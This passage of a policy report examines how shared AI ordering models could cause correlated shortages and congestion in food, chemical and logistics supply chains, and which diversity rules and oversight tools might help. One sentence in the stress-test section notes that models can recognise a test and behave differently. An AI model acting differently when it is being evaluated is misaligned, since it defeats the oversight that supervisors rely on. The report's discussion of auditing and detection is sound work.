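Joo and colleagues based the port in their typhoon experiment on satellite records of ships' daily visits to 136 ports in 30 countries. Between 2019 and 2025, storms passed within 400 kilometres of these ports 1,501 times, counting each port separately. Ship visits fell sharply in 46% of these cases. Ports lost 1.8 days of normal traffic in the median disruption, and more than about 3.2 days in one in ten.

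Ports typically took four times as long to clear the backlog as the stoppage had lasted, counting only the 488 disruptions after which they made up at least half of their lost ship visits. In most of the other disruptions, ships may have gone elsewhere or cancelled their visits.

A port that takes four days to clear one day's backlog has spare capacity equal to about a quarter of its normal traffic. That is considerably more than the 9% by which Ningbo-Zhoushan raised its volume after Typhoon Dolphin. But extra orders use up spare capacity just when the port needs it:

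days to clear the backlog = days closed / (spare capacity − extra traffic)

Both spare capacity and extra traffic are shares of normal traffic. For a port with 25% spare capacity that closes for three days, the formula gives:

| Extra traffic after reopening | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 25% | Never, while the extra traffic lasts |

One importer's extra cargo would barely lengthen the queue at a large port. If most importers used a model that reacted to the closure by ordering more, the queue could grow from two weeks to two months.

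The typhoon experiment shows that the choice of model would matter. While the port was closed, the importer run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered about 2.2 extra units a day, compared with normal demand of four. Those units could arrive only after the port reopened, when it was already working at its limit. The importers run by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol ordered slightly less than usual. The simulated port served only one importer, so the effect of many importers ordering together is inferred.

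### Other ports, lorries and warehouses

Cargo can sometimes go through another port, but some products depend heavily on one route. The Short Straits, the ferry and tunnel crossings between south-east England and northern France, carry about 18% of Britain's imports of food, drink and animal feed by volume. Defra reports higher shares for fresh products. The last column of this table is calculated from those shares.

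| Imports | Share through the Short Straits | Extra volume other routes would need to carry if it closed |
|---|---|---|
| All food, drink and feed | 18% | 22% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 29% | 41% |
| Meat | 39% | 64% |
| Dairy and eggs | 42% | 72% |

The last column doesn't show how much total port capacity Britain would need, because a port could make room for more cheese by handling less of something else. But fresh food also needs fast crossings and refrigeration. Defra says there isn't enough evidence to judge how easily food could switch between ports, but that diverting all traffic from the east coast would probably cause delays elsewhere.

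Spare lorries are useful only if drivers are available. In the United States, drivers can drive for 11 hours before they must take a ten-hour break. According to the EPA, chemical distributors generally serve customers within a five-hour drive so that the driver can return the same day. On the longest of these trips, a traffic jam that adds more than an hour of driving would force the driver to take the ten-hour break before getting back. If many firms sent lorries to the same place at once, even moderate congestion could put some of those lorries out of use until the next day.

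Full warehouses can have the same effect. Suppose a warehouse has room for ten days' deliveries and is 90% full. If shops take 10% less than arrives each day, the warehouse fills in ten days. If they take 50% less, it fills in two. Lorries then have to wait outside with their loads, so a mistake in forecasting sales causes a shortage of transport.

Drivers and terminal staff can see a queue forming, but a firm's routing agent may only have data showing that its own delivery is late. It would need live capacity figures, like those that spread the loads in Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, to detect the queue. A shared routing mistake is easier to reverse than the disruption from a typhoon, because the port is still open and lorries that have not yet arrived can turn back.

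The most plausible shared error in logistics is that many agents choose the same port, haulier or delivery time after a disruption. Booking limits, higher prices and live information about capacity could stop queues from growing. The evidence for this error is stronger than for shared errors in food or chemicals, because in the simulation rival firms used one model and competed for the same hauliers. However, this evidence is only simulated, and the recorded delays at real ports were caused by storms rather than bad routing advice.

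### Which sector is most exposed to which mistake

Fresh food is the most exposed to under-ordering. A shop that orders too little milk can run out the next morning, but it can also correct its order the next day, which helps to limit the harm. A chemical plant can also run short after its customers order too little, but in the example above they had to be wrong for more than five days.

Over-ordering is more dangerous in chemicals than in food. When grocers order too much fresh food, they lose money and some of it is wasted, but other buyers can usually find something else to eat. Chemical producers may be unable to raise output for weeks, so if one industry orders more chlorine than it needs, a waterworks could run short. Giving essential users priority reduces this danger as long as other users have enough to give up.

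Of the three sectors, logistics is the most exposed to congestion. Even correct decisions can overload a port or haulier if enough firms make them at the same time, and a backlog can last several times as long as the event that started it.

These judgements concern where a shared mistake would do the most damage, not how often one will happen. The sectors also depend on each other. Food companies wash fruit, vegetables and bagged salad with sodium hypochlorite, a chemical made from chlorine, and US chlorine travels mainly by rail. A grocer with a well-tested ordering model could still have no salad to sell because many chemical buyers or freight planners had made the same mistake.

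## Would requiring different models help?

However well a firm tests its own model, it can't prevent the mistakes that other buyers make together. A regulator or a worried supplier might therefore want rival firms to plan with different models. Firms can differ in at least six ways, and each leaves something shared:

| What differs | Example | What the firms may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | One grocer uses Anthropic's models and another uses OpenAI's | Much of the training text, the planning software, live inputs |
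| Model family | Two grocers use different families from one provider | The provider's service, live inputs |
| Training data | A dairy trains a small model on its own sales | Live inputs, events missing from everyone's records |
| Live inputs | Two importers buy different weather forecasts | The model's way of reacting to a forecast |
| Objective | One haulier minimises cost and another minimises delay | The forecast behind both plans |
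| Decision method | One shop uses a model, another a fixed ordering rule, a third a human planner | The same news and the same sales |

Giving shippers different objectives may make little difference. In the freight simulation, some of the 50 shippers put cost first and others put reliability first, but many still chose the same haulier on the first day.

### Three parts of an error

Ross and colleagues divide the remainder of each agent's action into three parts. One is common to all agents from the same model family, one is common to every agent whatever its family, and one belongs to the individual agent. They assume that the three parts are unrelated and that each family's part is unrelated to the others'. The correlation between two firms is then the share of the variance that they have in common:

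- same family: family share + everyone's share
- different families: everyone's share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the family share is 0.3, everyone's share is 0.3 and the individual share is 0.4. Two firms that use the same family have an error correlation of 0.6, and two that use different families have a correlation of 0.3. For a large number of firms, the average depends on how they divide among the families:

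average correlation = everyone's share + family share × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Here s₁ is the fraction of firms that use the first family, s₂ is the fraction that use the second, and so on. The sum of the squares is the chance that two firms picked at random use the same family. With four families of equal share, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the average correlation is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.375.

| How firms divide among families | Average correlation | Standard deviation of the average error, as a share of one firm's |
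|---|---|---|
| All use one family | 0.60 | 77% |
| 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% | 0.46 | 68% |
| Two equal families | 0.45 | 67% |
| Four equal families | 0.375 | 61% |
| Ten equal families | 0.33 | 57% |
| Every firm has its own family | 0.30 | 55% |

Splitting the firms equally between two model families achieves half of the possible reduction in correlation. If 70% of firms use one family and the rest are spread equally over three others, the correlation is slightly higher than with two equal families. The spare stock a supplier needs is proportional to the standard deviation, so even four equal families would reduce that stock by only about a fifth.

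Changing provider does not reduce the part of the correlation that all agents share, whichever model they use. In Ross and colleagues' market, this part came mainly from the traders' identical starting positions, which made them run out of cash or reach their holding limits at similar times. Shops that all restock to the same level after a holiday could have a similar problem. False commentary sent to every agent also adds to this shared part.

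Nobody has measured these shares for supply orders. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models to estimate quantities, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. In this formula, the model-specific share is therefore 0.32 and the common share is 0.59, so dividing firms equally among four models would only reduce the average correlation from 0.91 to 0.67.

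Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of sharing a provider in their trading tests, so they conclude that adding providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. But they had only 21 pairs of models and could have missed a moderate effect.

### When the data leave something out

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether several models trained on the same data can avoid failing together. It distinguishes mistakes caused by chance in training from those caused by the data.

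Training usually involves random choices, which a number called a seed determines. If most seeds would produce a model that handles a case correctly, training several models with different seeds makes it unlikely that all of them will get it wrong. The proof requires stable training: with the same seed, two fresh datasets should nearly always lead to the same answer. Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, which must be below one half, and let u be the chance that two datasets lead to different answers. The argument has three steps:

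1. Each seed has a usual answer, the one it gives for most datasets. A seed whose usual answer is wrong errs at least half the time, so at most a fraction 2q of seeds can be like this.
2. For most datasets, at most a fraction √u of the seeds depart from their usual answers.
3. A model trained with a fresh seed therefore fails with a probability of at most 2q + √u, and k such models all fail with a probability of at most (2q + √u)ᵏ.

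If q is 5% and u is 1%, the chance that all four models fail is at most 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This holds for at least 90% of the datasets the developer might have drawn.

New seeds don't help when the data contain no evidence about a case. Suppose a certain kind of disruption appears in one record in 1,000, and that the records are independent:

| Records in the dataset | Chance that none contains the disruption |
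|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

If a disruption is missing from the data, a hundred models may be as likely to all fail as two. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, only more independent data can reduce this risk. They warn that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

Large sales datasets can contain little evidence about rare disruptions. Daily sales from 2,000 shops over 500 days make a million records, but they cover only 500 days. If a port has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing each day, independent of other days, there is a 61% chance that the data contain no closure. Every retailer could train its own model on these records and still be unprepared for one.

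Language models may do better because they were trained on accounts of disruptions in other places and years. But different models may have been trained on the same accounts, and an unusual combination, such as three typhoons in one season, may have few precedents. The theorems also cover only yes-or-no questions with a fixed right answer, so they don't show how far off order quantities would be.

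If firms trained their models on separate data, the models' failures could be independent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that where joint failure would be catastrophic, splitting a dataset to train two weaker models may be better than using one stronger model twice. Rival grocers already keep their sales data separate, but they lose some of this advantage if they all fine-tune the same foundation model on their own data.

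As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a base model has a blind spot for port closures. Firms that build on a model with the blind spot misjudge a closure 90% of the time, and other firms misjudge it 1% of the time. If three firms build on the same base model, the chance that all three fail is:

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.9³ = 7.3%

If each firm builds on a separately developed base model with the same independent risk of a blind spot, the chance is only about 0.1%. Each firm's own risk is 9.9% in both cases.

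### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the computer take the majority answer. This method, N-version programming, works best if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every program on a million random cases.

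Each program gave completely correct results in more than 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

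Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may find unusual faults more easily than faults caused by common misconceptions. If so, the faults that remain after testing will be more alike than the original ones. The same could happen if firms test their ordering agents on similar routine cases.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote using various coding tools, models and programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected. In 158 pairs made with different coding tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed in exactly the same cases. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

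Diversity still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the original average, and voting removed its influence. Some groups still failed in 419 cases because at least two of their three programs were wrong.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results when they tested twelve models on 224 programming problems for *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. But the same-model groups were right more often, on 94% of problems compared with 91%, probably because the stronger models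 wrote more programs that passed the initial screening and so made up more of these groups. A diverse group can therefore be less reliable than a uniform group of better programs.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that programs' failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values. Their score for this overlap, which is zero when failures coincide no more than chance would predict, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on extreme ones. But the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many extreme tests. That alone would have raised the score to about 3 for the same degree of overlap, so the result is only weak evidence that models fail together more often in unusual situations.

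These voting results apply most directly to a single firm that consults several models, because rival firms don't vote on each other's orders. A firm can also treat disagreement between models as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 in which two programs ran side by side. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. A grocer could hold an order for review when two methods disagree, although this would not detect mistakes that both methods make.

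### Why firms don't diversify unprompted

Firms usually have good reason to choose the most capable model, even if a more varied market would be safer for everyone. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. When a grocer moves away from a model family that many other firms use, its supplier and rivals get much of the benefit, but the grocer bears the cost of switching.

A firm may protect itself in a way that makes it more like its rivals. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that when banks spread their investments more widely, each is less likely to fail, but a crisis that hits many banks becomes more likely. For example, suppose two food manufacturers each need a full load of grain. Each of two suppliers delivers a random amount, with anything from nothing to a full load equally likely. A manufacturer has to stop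 if it receives less than 10% of what it needs.

| How the manufacturers buy | Chance that a given manufacturer stops | Chance that both stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different supplier | 10% | 1% |
| Both split their orders equally between the two suppliers | 2% | 2% |

Splitting orders makes each manufacturer one-fifth as likely to stop, but they now always stop together. Society still gains from the split unless losing both manufacturers at once is more than 18 times as harmful as losing one. The harm could be that great if the two made most of a country's bread, but probably not if shoppers could easily buy something else.

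Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) extended this argument to many banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. If simultaneous failures are especially costly, a regulator may want banks to hold more varied assets than the banks themselves would choose.

Requiring each firm to use several models is therefore different from requiring firms to differ from one another. If every grocer averages the advice of the same four model families, the grocers will order more alike, but this isn't necessarily worse for their supplier. With the invented shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the errors in the combined orders of many grocers have the same variance whether each grocer averages all four families or a quarter of the grocers use each one. Averaging also makes each grocer's own errors smaller. But if trouble begins only when an error passes some limit, grocers that all average are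 more likely to get into trouble at the same time, like Wagner's banks.

The effect of switching also depends on which model a firm drops and which it adopts. *Efficient Asset Allocations*, a 2009 paper, points out that a bank that buys more of an asset becomes more similar to banks that already hold a lot of it and less similar to those that don't. Likewise, a grocer that switches from a model family with 70% of the market to one with 10% makes the market more varied, and the reverse switch makes it less varied. A rule that only encouraged firms to change models could therefore increase or reduce variety.

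### The case against a mandate

Requiring different models would force some firms to use a worse one. In the example with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, moving from one family to four equal ones helps the supplier only if the standard deviation of firms' errors rises by less than 26%. With Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations, the limit would be about 17%. The firms themselves would need more safety stock if their errors increased at all. The typhoon experiment also suggested that choosing a good model can matter more than having a variety.

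Requiring different models could also discourage firms from sharing useful information. In the simulation of a five-firm chain, companies did better when they all used the retailer's forecast. The requirement should therefore apply to rivals that buy from the same supplier, not to a buyer and its supplier.

More models also mean more systems to secure. Suppose each provider has an independent 5% chance of a serious security breach in a year. If all firms use one provider, there is a 5% chance of a breach that affects them all. If they divide equally among four, the chance of at least one breach is 18.5%, but each breach affects only a quarter of them. A supplier that can cope with a quarter of its customers making mistakes would prefer them to be split among four providers. But a firm that connects all four models to its ordering system has four sets of access to protect.

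Firms might comply with the rule without becoming any less alike. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A regulator could test models for such similarities, but rare joint failures are very hard to rule out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. It would take about 30,000 days of tests without a joint failure, or 120 years of working days, to show with 95% confidence that two ordering agents fail together on fewer than one day in 10,000. Simulating those days would be quicker, but the results would only be as reliable as the simulation.

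### Three possible rules

A rule could limit the share of firms that use one provider, require a fallback that doesn't depend on a model, or require rivals to use different inputs. These estimates of what each would do are judgements, because nobody has tested such rules in a supply chain:

| Failure | Limit on each provider's share | Non-model fallback | Different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service stops | Fewer firms affected | Orders continue | No effect |
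| One model family misreads a port notice | Fewer firms affected | Helps if someone notices the mistake | Helps if another source gives the correct date |
| Every agent receives the same false report | Little effect | Helps if the fallback ignores reports | Fewer firms affected |
| Most models order too much after a storm warning | Some reduction | Helps if the fallback is a good rule | Little effect if the warning is accurate |
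| Attackers compromise a shared gateway | No effect | Orders can continue, but passwords are still stolen | No effect |
| Firms use different models but all expect a long slump | No effect | Could repeat the mistake | May help |

Limiting each provider's share helps most when a fault is confined to one provider. When an OpenAI database failed in November 2026, firms that used other providers' models could have kept working. Such a limit would not have prevented the LiteLLM compromise from affecting many firms, because the gateway served users of many models. It also would not have stopped carmakers from cancelling their chip orders in 2020, since they had no model in common.

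The limit would also need to apply to the right group of firms. Four model families could each have a quarter of the national market while all of one dairy's customers used the same family. A limit based on the number of firms could still leave suppliers at risk if a few large chains placed most of the orders.

A fallback that doesn't use a model covers more kinds of failure, including some that affect every provider. In the typhoon experiment, a simple ordering rule had lower costs than any of the models. A firm could switch to such a rule during an outage, or compare each of its agent's orders with the rule's and hold back unusual ones.

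In the milk example, fifty shops misread a storm warning and each ordered 130 crates instead of 100. If their software had limited orders to 10% above the rule's figure of 100, the dairy would have received 500 extra crates instead of 1,500. But if a real heatwave had raised demand to 130 crates, the same limit would have left each shop 20 crates short. Planners would need to be able to override the limit, and have enough time and experience to do so well.

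A fallback for when models disagree is also harder to design for orders than for trains. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned signals red when its two programs disagreed, because a stopped train is usually safe. No default order is always safe, since ordering nothing can empty the shelves and repeating last week's order can be wrong before a holiday.

The fallback could itself cause correlated failures. If an outage made forty grocers switch to a rule that closely followed each day's sales, they could all overreact to the same busy day. A forecast based on the last 30 days would make this less likely.

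Of the three remedies, only different inputs directly target the error that all firms share. If they made half of that error independent across firms, the average correlation in the invented example would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, even if every firm kept the same model family. Splitting the firms equally between two families would alone produce the same drop. Combining different inputs with four equal families would lower the correlation to 0.225.

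Some evidence suggests this could help. In Das and colleagues' weather and electricity tests, Gemini worked from written records, and its errors resembled those of the time-series models much less than those models' errors resembled one another. But Gemini differed from the other models in type as well as input, so the tests do not show how much the input alone contributed.

Different sources may also depend on the same original data. A firm that has to use a poorer weather forecast will also make more mistakes. It may be better to let every firm use the best public forecast and add information that its rivals lack, such as local bookings or its own customers' plans.

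None of the three rules would do much to reduce congestion caused by sensible decisions, because hauliers using different models, fixed rules or separate weather forecasts could still all choose the faster port.

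## What oversight could see and require

Suppose an auditor tests 20 firms' ordering systems separately on the same 50 scenarios, and each system fails one. Every firm's report shows a 98% pass rate, whether the systems failed 20 different scenarios or all failed the same one. The auditor would have to compare the reports to tell which happened. A supplier to all 20 firms could cope if the systems failed in different scenarios, but perhaps not if they all failed in the same one.

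Testing the shared model on its own leaves a similar gap. A test may show that the model misreads a port notice, but not how many of a dairy's customers use that model or how much milk the dairy can spare. Ross and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks measure neither the size of models' errors nor the correlation between them, the two quantities that determine the risk floor.

A supervisor, meaning a public body that oversees firms, could use several tools to fill the gap:

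| Tool | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of the models that firms depend on | One supplier's customers all using the same model family | Whether the model makes mistakes |
| Joint stress test | Systems that overreact to the same news | Events nobody thought to include |
| Limits or human approval for unusual orders | Sudden surges | Small changes by many firms at once |
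| Practice at running without the model | Firms that can't place orders during an outage | Mistakes while the model is working |
| Staged model updates | New faults that appear in ordinary conditions | Old faults, and new ones that appear only in a crisis |
| Incident reporting | The same mistake at several firms | Mistakes nobody notices |

### A register of models

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their IT service contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors used these registers to identify the suppliers the financial system depends on most.

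A register for supply chains would need to list each firm's model, planning software, gateway, main data feeds and main suppliers, and the decisions the firm leaves to the model. Without the suppliers, the supervisor couldn't tell that all of one dairy's customers had chosen the same model family.

Even a simple survey can measure concentration. British regulators asked financial firms about their AI in 2024, and the three most common model providers made up 44% of those the firms named, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

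But firms may not know what they are using. In the 2026 edition of the survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A small grocer is unlikely to know more about the AI it buys than a bank does.

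Planning software vendors could provide much of the information overseers need. One vendor can report which models serve hundreds of customers, which would spare small firms most of the cost of reporting. Oversight should still cover small firms, because many of them can fail at once. Suppose 190 independent shops together buy a fifth of a dairy's milk through the same ordering software. A failure in that software would affect the dairy as much as a mistake by one very large customer.

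The register must also include the vendors' own suppliers. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, notes that IT outages on the day the EU published its list of critical providers showed how much depends on companies further down the chain. A gateway such as LiteLLM could easily be missing from a list of the software that grocers buy. The register would be useful to attackers, so the supervisor should restrict access and publish only totals.

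### Twenty firms and fifty scenarios

A joint stress test would show whether firms that appear from the register to rely on the same models also make the same mistakes. The design here uses invented numbers and adapts Ross and colleagues' method of giving several models the same trading scenarios. No supervisor is known to have run such a test on a supply chain.

1. **Choose the firms.** The supervisor uses the register to find 20 distributors that buy solvent from one chemical plant. Each normally needs 100 tonnes a week. The plant can deliver up to 2,400 tonnes a week and can't run below 1,200.
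2. **Write the scenarios.** Ten describe ordinary weeks, ten a real change in demand, ten an interruption in supply, ten a misleading or ambiguous message, and ten a combination such as a strike during a heatwave. They stay secret until the test.
3. **Run the systems.** Each firm uses a copy of its planning system, with its usual instructions and approval limits but no way to send orders out. It runs every scenario five times, because a model's answers vary. This produces 5,000 orders.
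4. **Calculate the errors.** For each scenario, the supervisor works out the best order given what the firm could have known, and subtracts it from the firm's order.
5. **Compare the firms.** The supervisor calculates the average error in each scenario and the correlation between errors for each of the 190 pairs of firms. It then adds up the 20 orders and compares the total with what the plant can deliver.

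The best order in step 4 must be based on the information available at the time. Otherwise an unpredictable event would look like a shared mistake, as in Spiro's comparison of forecasts.

The firms should go through the test twice, once with identical stocks and sales and once with their own. Identical data isolate the effect of the models and software, while the firms' own data show what the plant would really face. Some of the results might look like this:

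| Scenario | Tonnes the firms should order | Tonnes they order | Can the plant cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 2,000 | 2,040 | Yes |
| Fire at a rival plant | 2,400 | 2,380 | Yes |
| Rise in demand, correctly forecast | 2,600 | 2,650 | No |
| Strike notice with an ambiguous date | 2,000 | 3,100 | No |
| False report of a slump | 2,000 | 900 | No |

After the strike notice, each firm orders 155 tonnes instead of 100. The plant has 400 tonnes to spare, so a test of one firm would raise little alarm. The plant could cover the same mistake by seven firms, but not by eight. After the false report, the plant has to make at least 300 tonnes a week more than customers want, so its tanks fill and it eventually stops.

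The rise in demand needs a different remedy. The firms order almost the right amount, and the plant would still be 200 tonnes short even if their orders were exactly right. More stock would help, but changing the models wouldn't. After the fire at the rival plant, individual firms might be wrong by 50 tonnes in either direction, but their errors cancel out.

To find the cause of a shared mistake, the supervisor can repeat the scenario and change one thing at a time, such as the model, the vendor's instructions or the wording of the notice. If writing the month in words removes the surge, port authorities can prevent the mistake simply by writing dates that way. The supervisor should also test experienced planners and a simple ordering rule on the same scenarios. If the planners misread the notice too, replacing the model may achieve little.

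A one-week test would also stop before the rationing starts. If orders total 3,100 tonnes, the plant can deliver only 77% of what each firm ordered, and the agents may inflate their next orders. Running every scenario for four weeks, with the deliveries fed back to the agents, would require 20,000 orders. At an assumed 50 cents per order, running the model would cost $10,000. Preparing safe copies of 20 planning systems would probably cost far more, though a vendor could prepare one design for all its customers.

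Fifty scenarios would give only a rough estimate of the correlation between any two firms. If the measured value were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68. The average over all pairs is more reliable, and the totals matter most to the plant.

Firms could pass the test and still be unsafe. If a fault appears in 1% of situations, 50 scenarios picked at random have about a 60% chance of missing it. Past shocks and near misses are therefore a better source of scenarios than random selection. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so the supervisor should check whether the orders they place in the test's ordinary weeks resemble their real orders.

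### Who sees the plans

The test would collect information that rivals must not share. Competition law in the EU, Britain and the United States restricts agreements between competitors, and exchanging plans for output, purchases or prices can count as such an agreement. Firms also have commercial reasons to hide how much stock they hold from one another.

The supervisor can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting each firm's orders separately and telling the firm only its own results and the group's total. This works for 20 firms but not for two, because each of the two could subtract its own order from the total to find its rival's. Where a few large buyers dominate, as in British groceries, the supervisor might publish only whether the total exceeded capacity.

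The US Department of Transportation launched a scheme of this kind, Freight Logistics Optimization Works (FLOW), in 2022. Importers share information about their upcoming orders, and transport companies share information about their capacity. Participants get a combined picture of demand and capacity without seeing each other's records.

Spreading out the maintenance of chemical plants could work in a similar way. Large power stations in the EU must already publish their planned outages. Chemical producers could give their shutdown dates to a supervisor, which would publish the capacity due to be offline each week without naming plants. Producers could still use these totals to see when supply will be short and raise prices.

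Governments can relax competition rules in an emergency, as Britain did in March 2020 so that supermarkets could pool deliveries and share information about stock. A shortage caused by AI ordering agents might be over before ministers could act, so authorities would need to agree the conditions for such an exemption in advance.

### Catching a bad order before it ships

Alarms on a supplier's total orders can catch changes that limits on individual orders miss. In the earlier example of 20 distributors with unrelated errors, the standard deviation was 20 units for each order and 89 for the total. If a shared fault makes each distributor order 15 units more, the change is less than one standard deviation for any firm, but the total rises by 300 units, or 3.4 standard deviations. The supplier could notice this on the first day, although the rise would stand out less if customers' orders usually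 moved together.

The supplier could then hold the unusual part of the orders for a day and ask customers what had changed, though fresh milk could not wait that long. Stock exchanges use a similar device, the circuit breaker, which stops trading when a price moves too far. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) recommend considering wider use of circuit breakers as AI spreads through finance. They also warn that markets can become unstable as prices approach the limit. Buyers who expected a supplier to hold large orders might likewise rush to order first.

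Human approval can fail when firms need it most. Suppose an agent places 2,000 orders a day and a planner spends three minutes checking each unusual one. If 2% are unusual, the checks take two hours. If a storm warning makes 40% unusual, the checks take 40 hours, and the planner will either delay the orders or approve them unread. Software could group the orders by the news that prompted them, so the planner could make one decision about the storm instead of 800 about individual orders. Reviewers should also look for unusually small orders, since these can force a chemical plant to stop.

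Practicing without the model prepares firms for an outage and preserves planners' skills, which Cecchetti and colleagues note can fade when people rely on AI. A grocer might spend one day every few months placing its orders by a fallback rule and recording how long this takes and what goes wrong. Rival grocers should choose different days so that they don't all switch to similar rules at once.

Model providers can limit new faults by updating a few customers first, although small errors take time to show. Detecting the average excess of five units in the earlier example takes about 64 orders, which five firms ordering daily would produce in 13 days.

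A fault that appears only during storms could still go unnoticed during two weeks of good weather. Delaying an update also leaves firms exposed for longer when it fixes a security weakness. Providers could release urgent security fixes to everyone at once and make other changes gradually, starting with firms that have different suppliers.

Some faults will escape all these checks, so supervisors also need reports of mistakes that did no harm. A buyer who corrects an order after an agent misreads a date in a notice may think the error too trivial to report. If three rivals report the same error, with the model version and the text of the notice, a supervisor can warn everyone else who uses that model.

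Reporting has to be easy for this to work. If 20 firms make the same mistake and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the supervisor has a 61% chance of receiving at least two reports. If each firm's chance is 30%, the supervisor's rises to 99%. Firms are more likely to report if the supervisor keeps their names confidential and doesn't punish them for mistakes they have already corrected.

### What existing laws cover

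Most laws that apply to food, chemicals and transport deal with accidents, attacks or outages. This table covers the main rules on AI, cybersecurity and continuity of service:

| Rules | Food | Chemicals | Transport | Would they cover shared planning errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Through the model | Through the model | Through the model | Possibly, if the harm is severe |
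| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Not ordinary planning | Not ordinary planning | Some safety systems | Rarely |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Producers and wholesalers | Yes | Ports, shipping, rail and air, but not ordinary hauliers | Rarely |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Large firms that governments select | No | Operators that governments select | Possibly |
| US cyber incident reporting law of 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
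| UK network security regulations of 2018 | No | No | Large operators | Rarely |

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

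The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health or safety that can spread widely through the firms using a model. A shared ordering fault that left waterworks without chlorine might qualify. But the code of practice that explains providers' duties on such risks lists only four that every provider must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, though they may not know which of their customers share a supplier.

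The EU has delayed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. They do not affect the timetable for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

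According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the uses covered from December 2027 include critical infrastructure. That category covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The amendments also exclude tools that only assist users or optimise performance, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that orders milk would normally fall outside the rules, but one that orders chlorine for a waterworks is harder to classify.

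Dividing supervision between regulators could also make a shared fault harder to trace. The EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. But if SAP builds a planning agent on Claude, a national authority will normally supervise the agent while the AI Office oversees the model.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers medium-sized and large firms in many sectors. These firms must manage risks to their computer systems and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A firm could therefore have to report an attack on a gateway. If an agent misread a date while working normally, the firm would probably have nothing to report, because nobody would have compromised its systems or data.

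The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers a wider range of causes, including accidents and natural disasters. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the firms that provide essential services. Those firms must assess anything that could disrupt their services and report serious disruptions. A bad order that emptied a food wholesaler's warehouse might count as a serious disruption, whatever its cause.

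The directive doesn't cover chemicals as a sector, but it covers drinking water, so a waterworks could consider its chlorine supply. Each firm makes its own assessment, and no assessment would show that rivals had the same weakness. National governments must also assess risks across sectors at least every four years. They could add shared planning models to these assessments without a new law.

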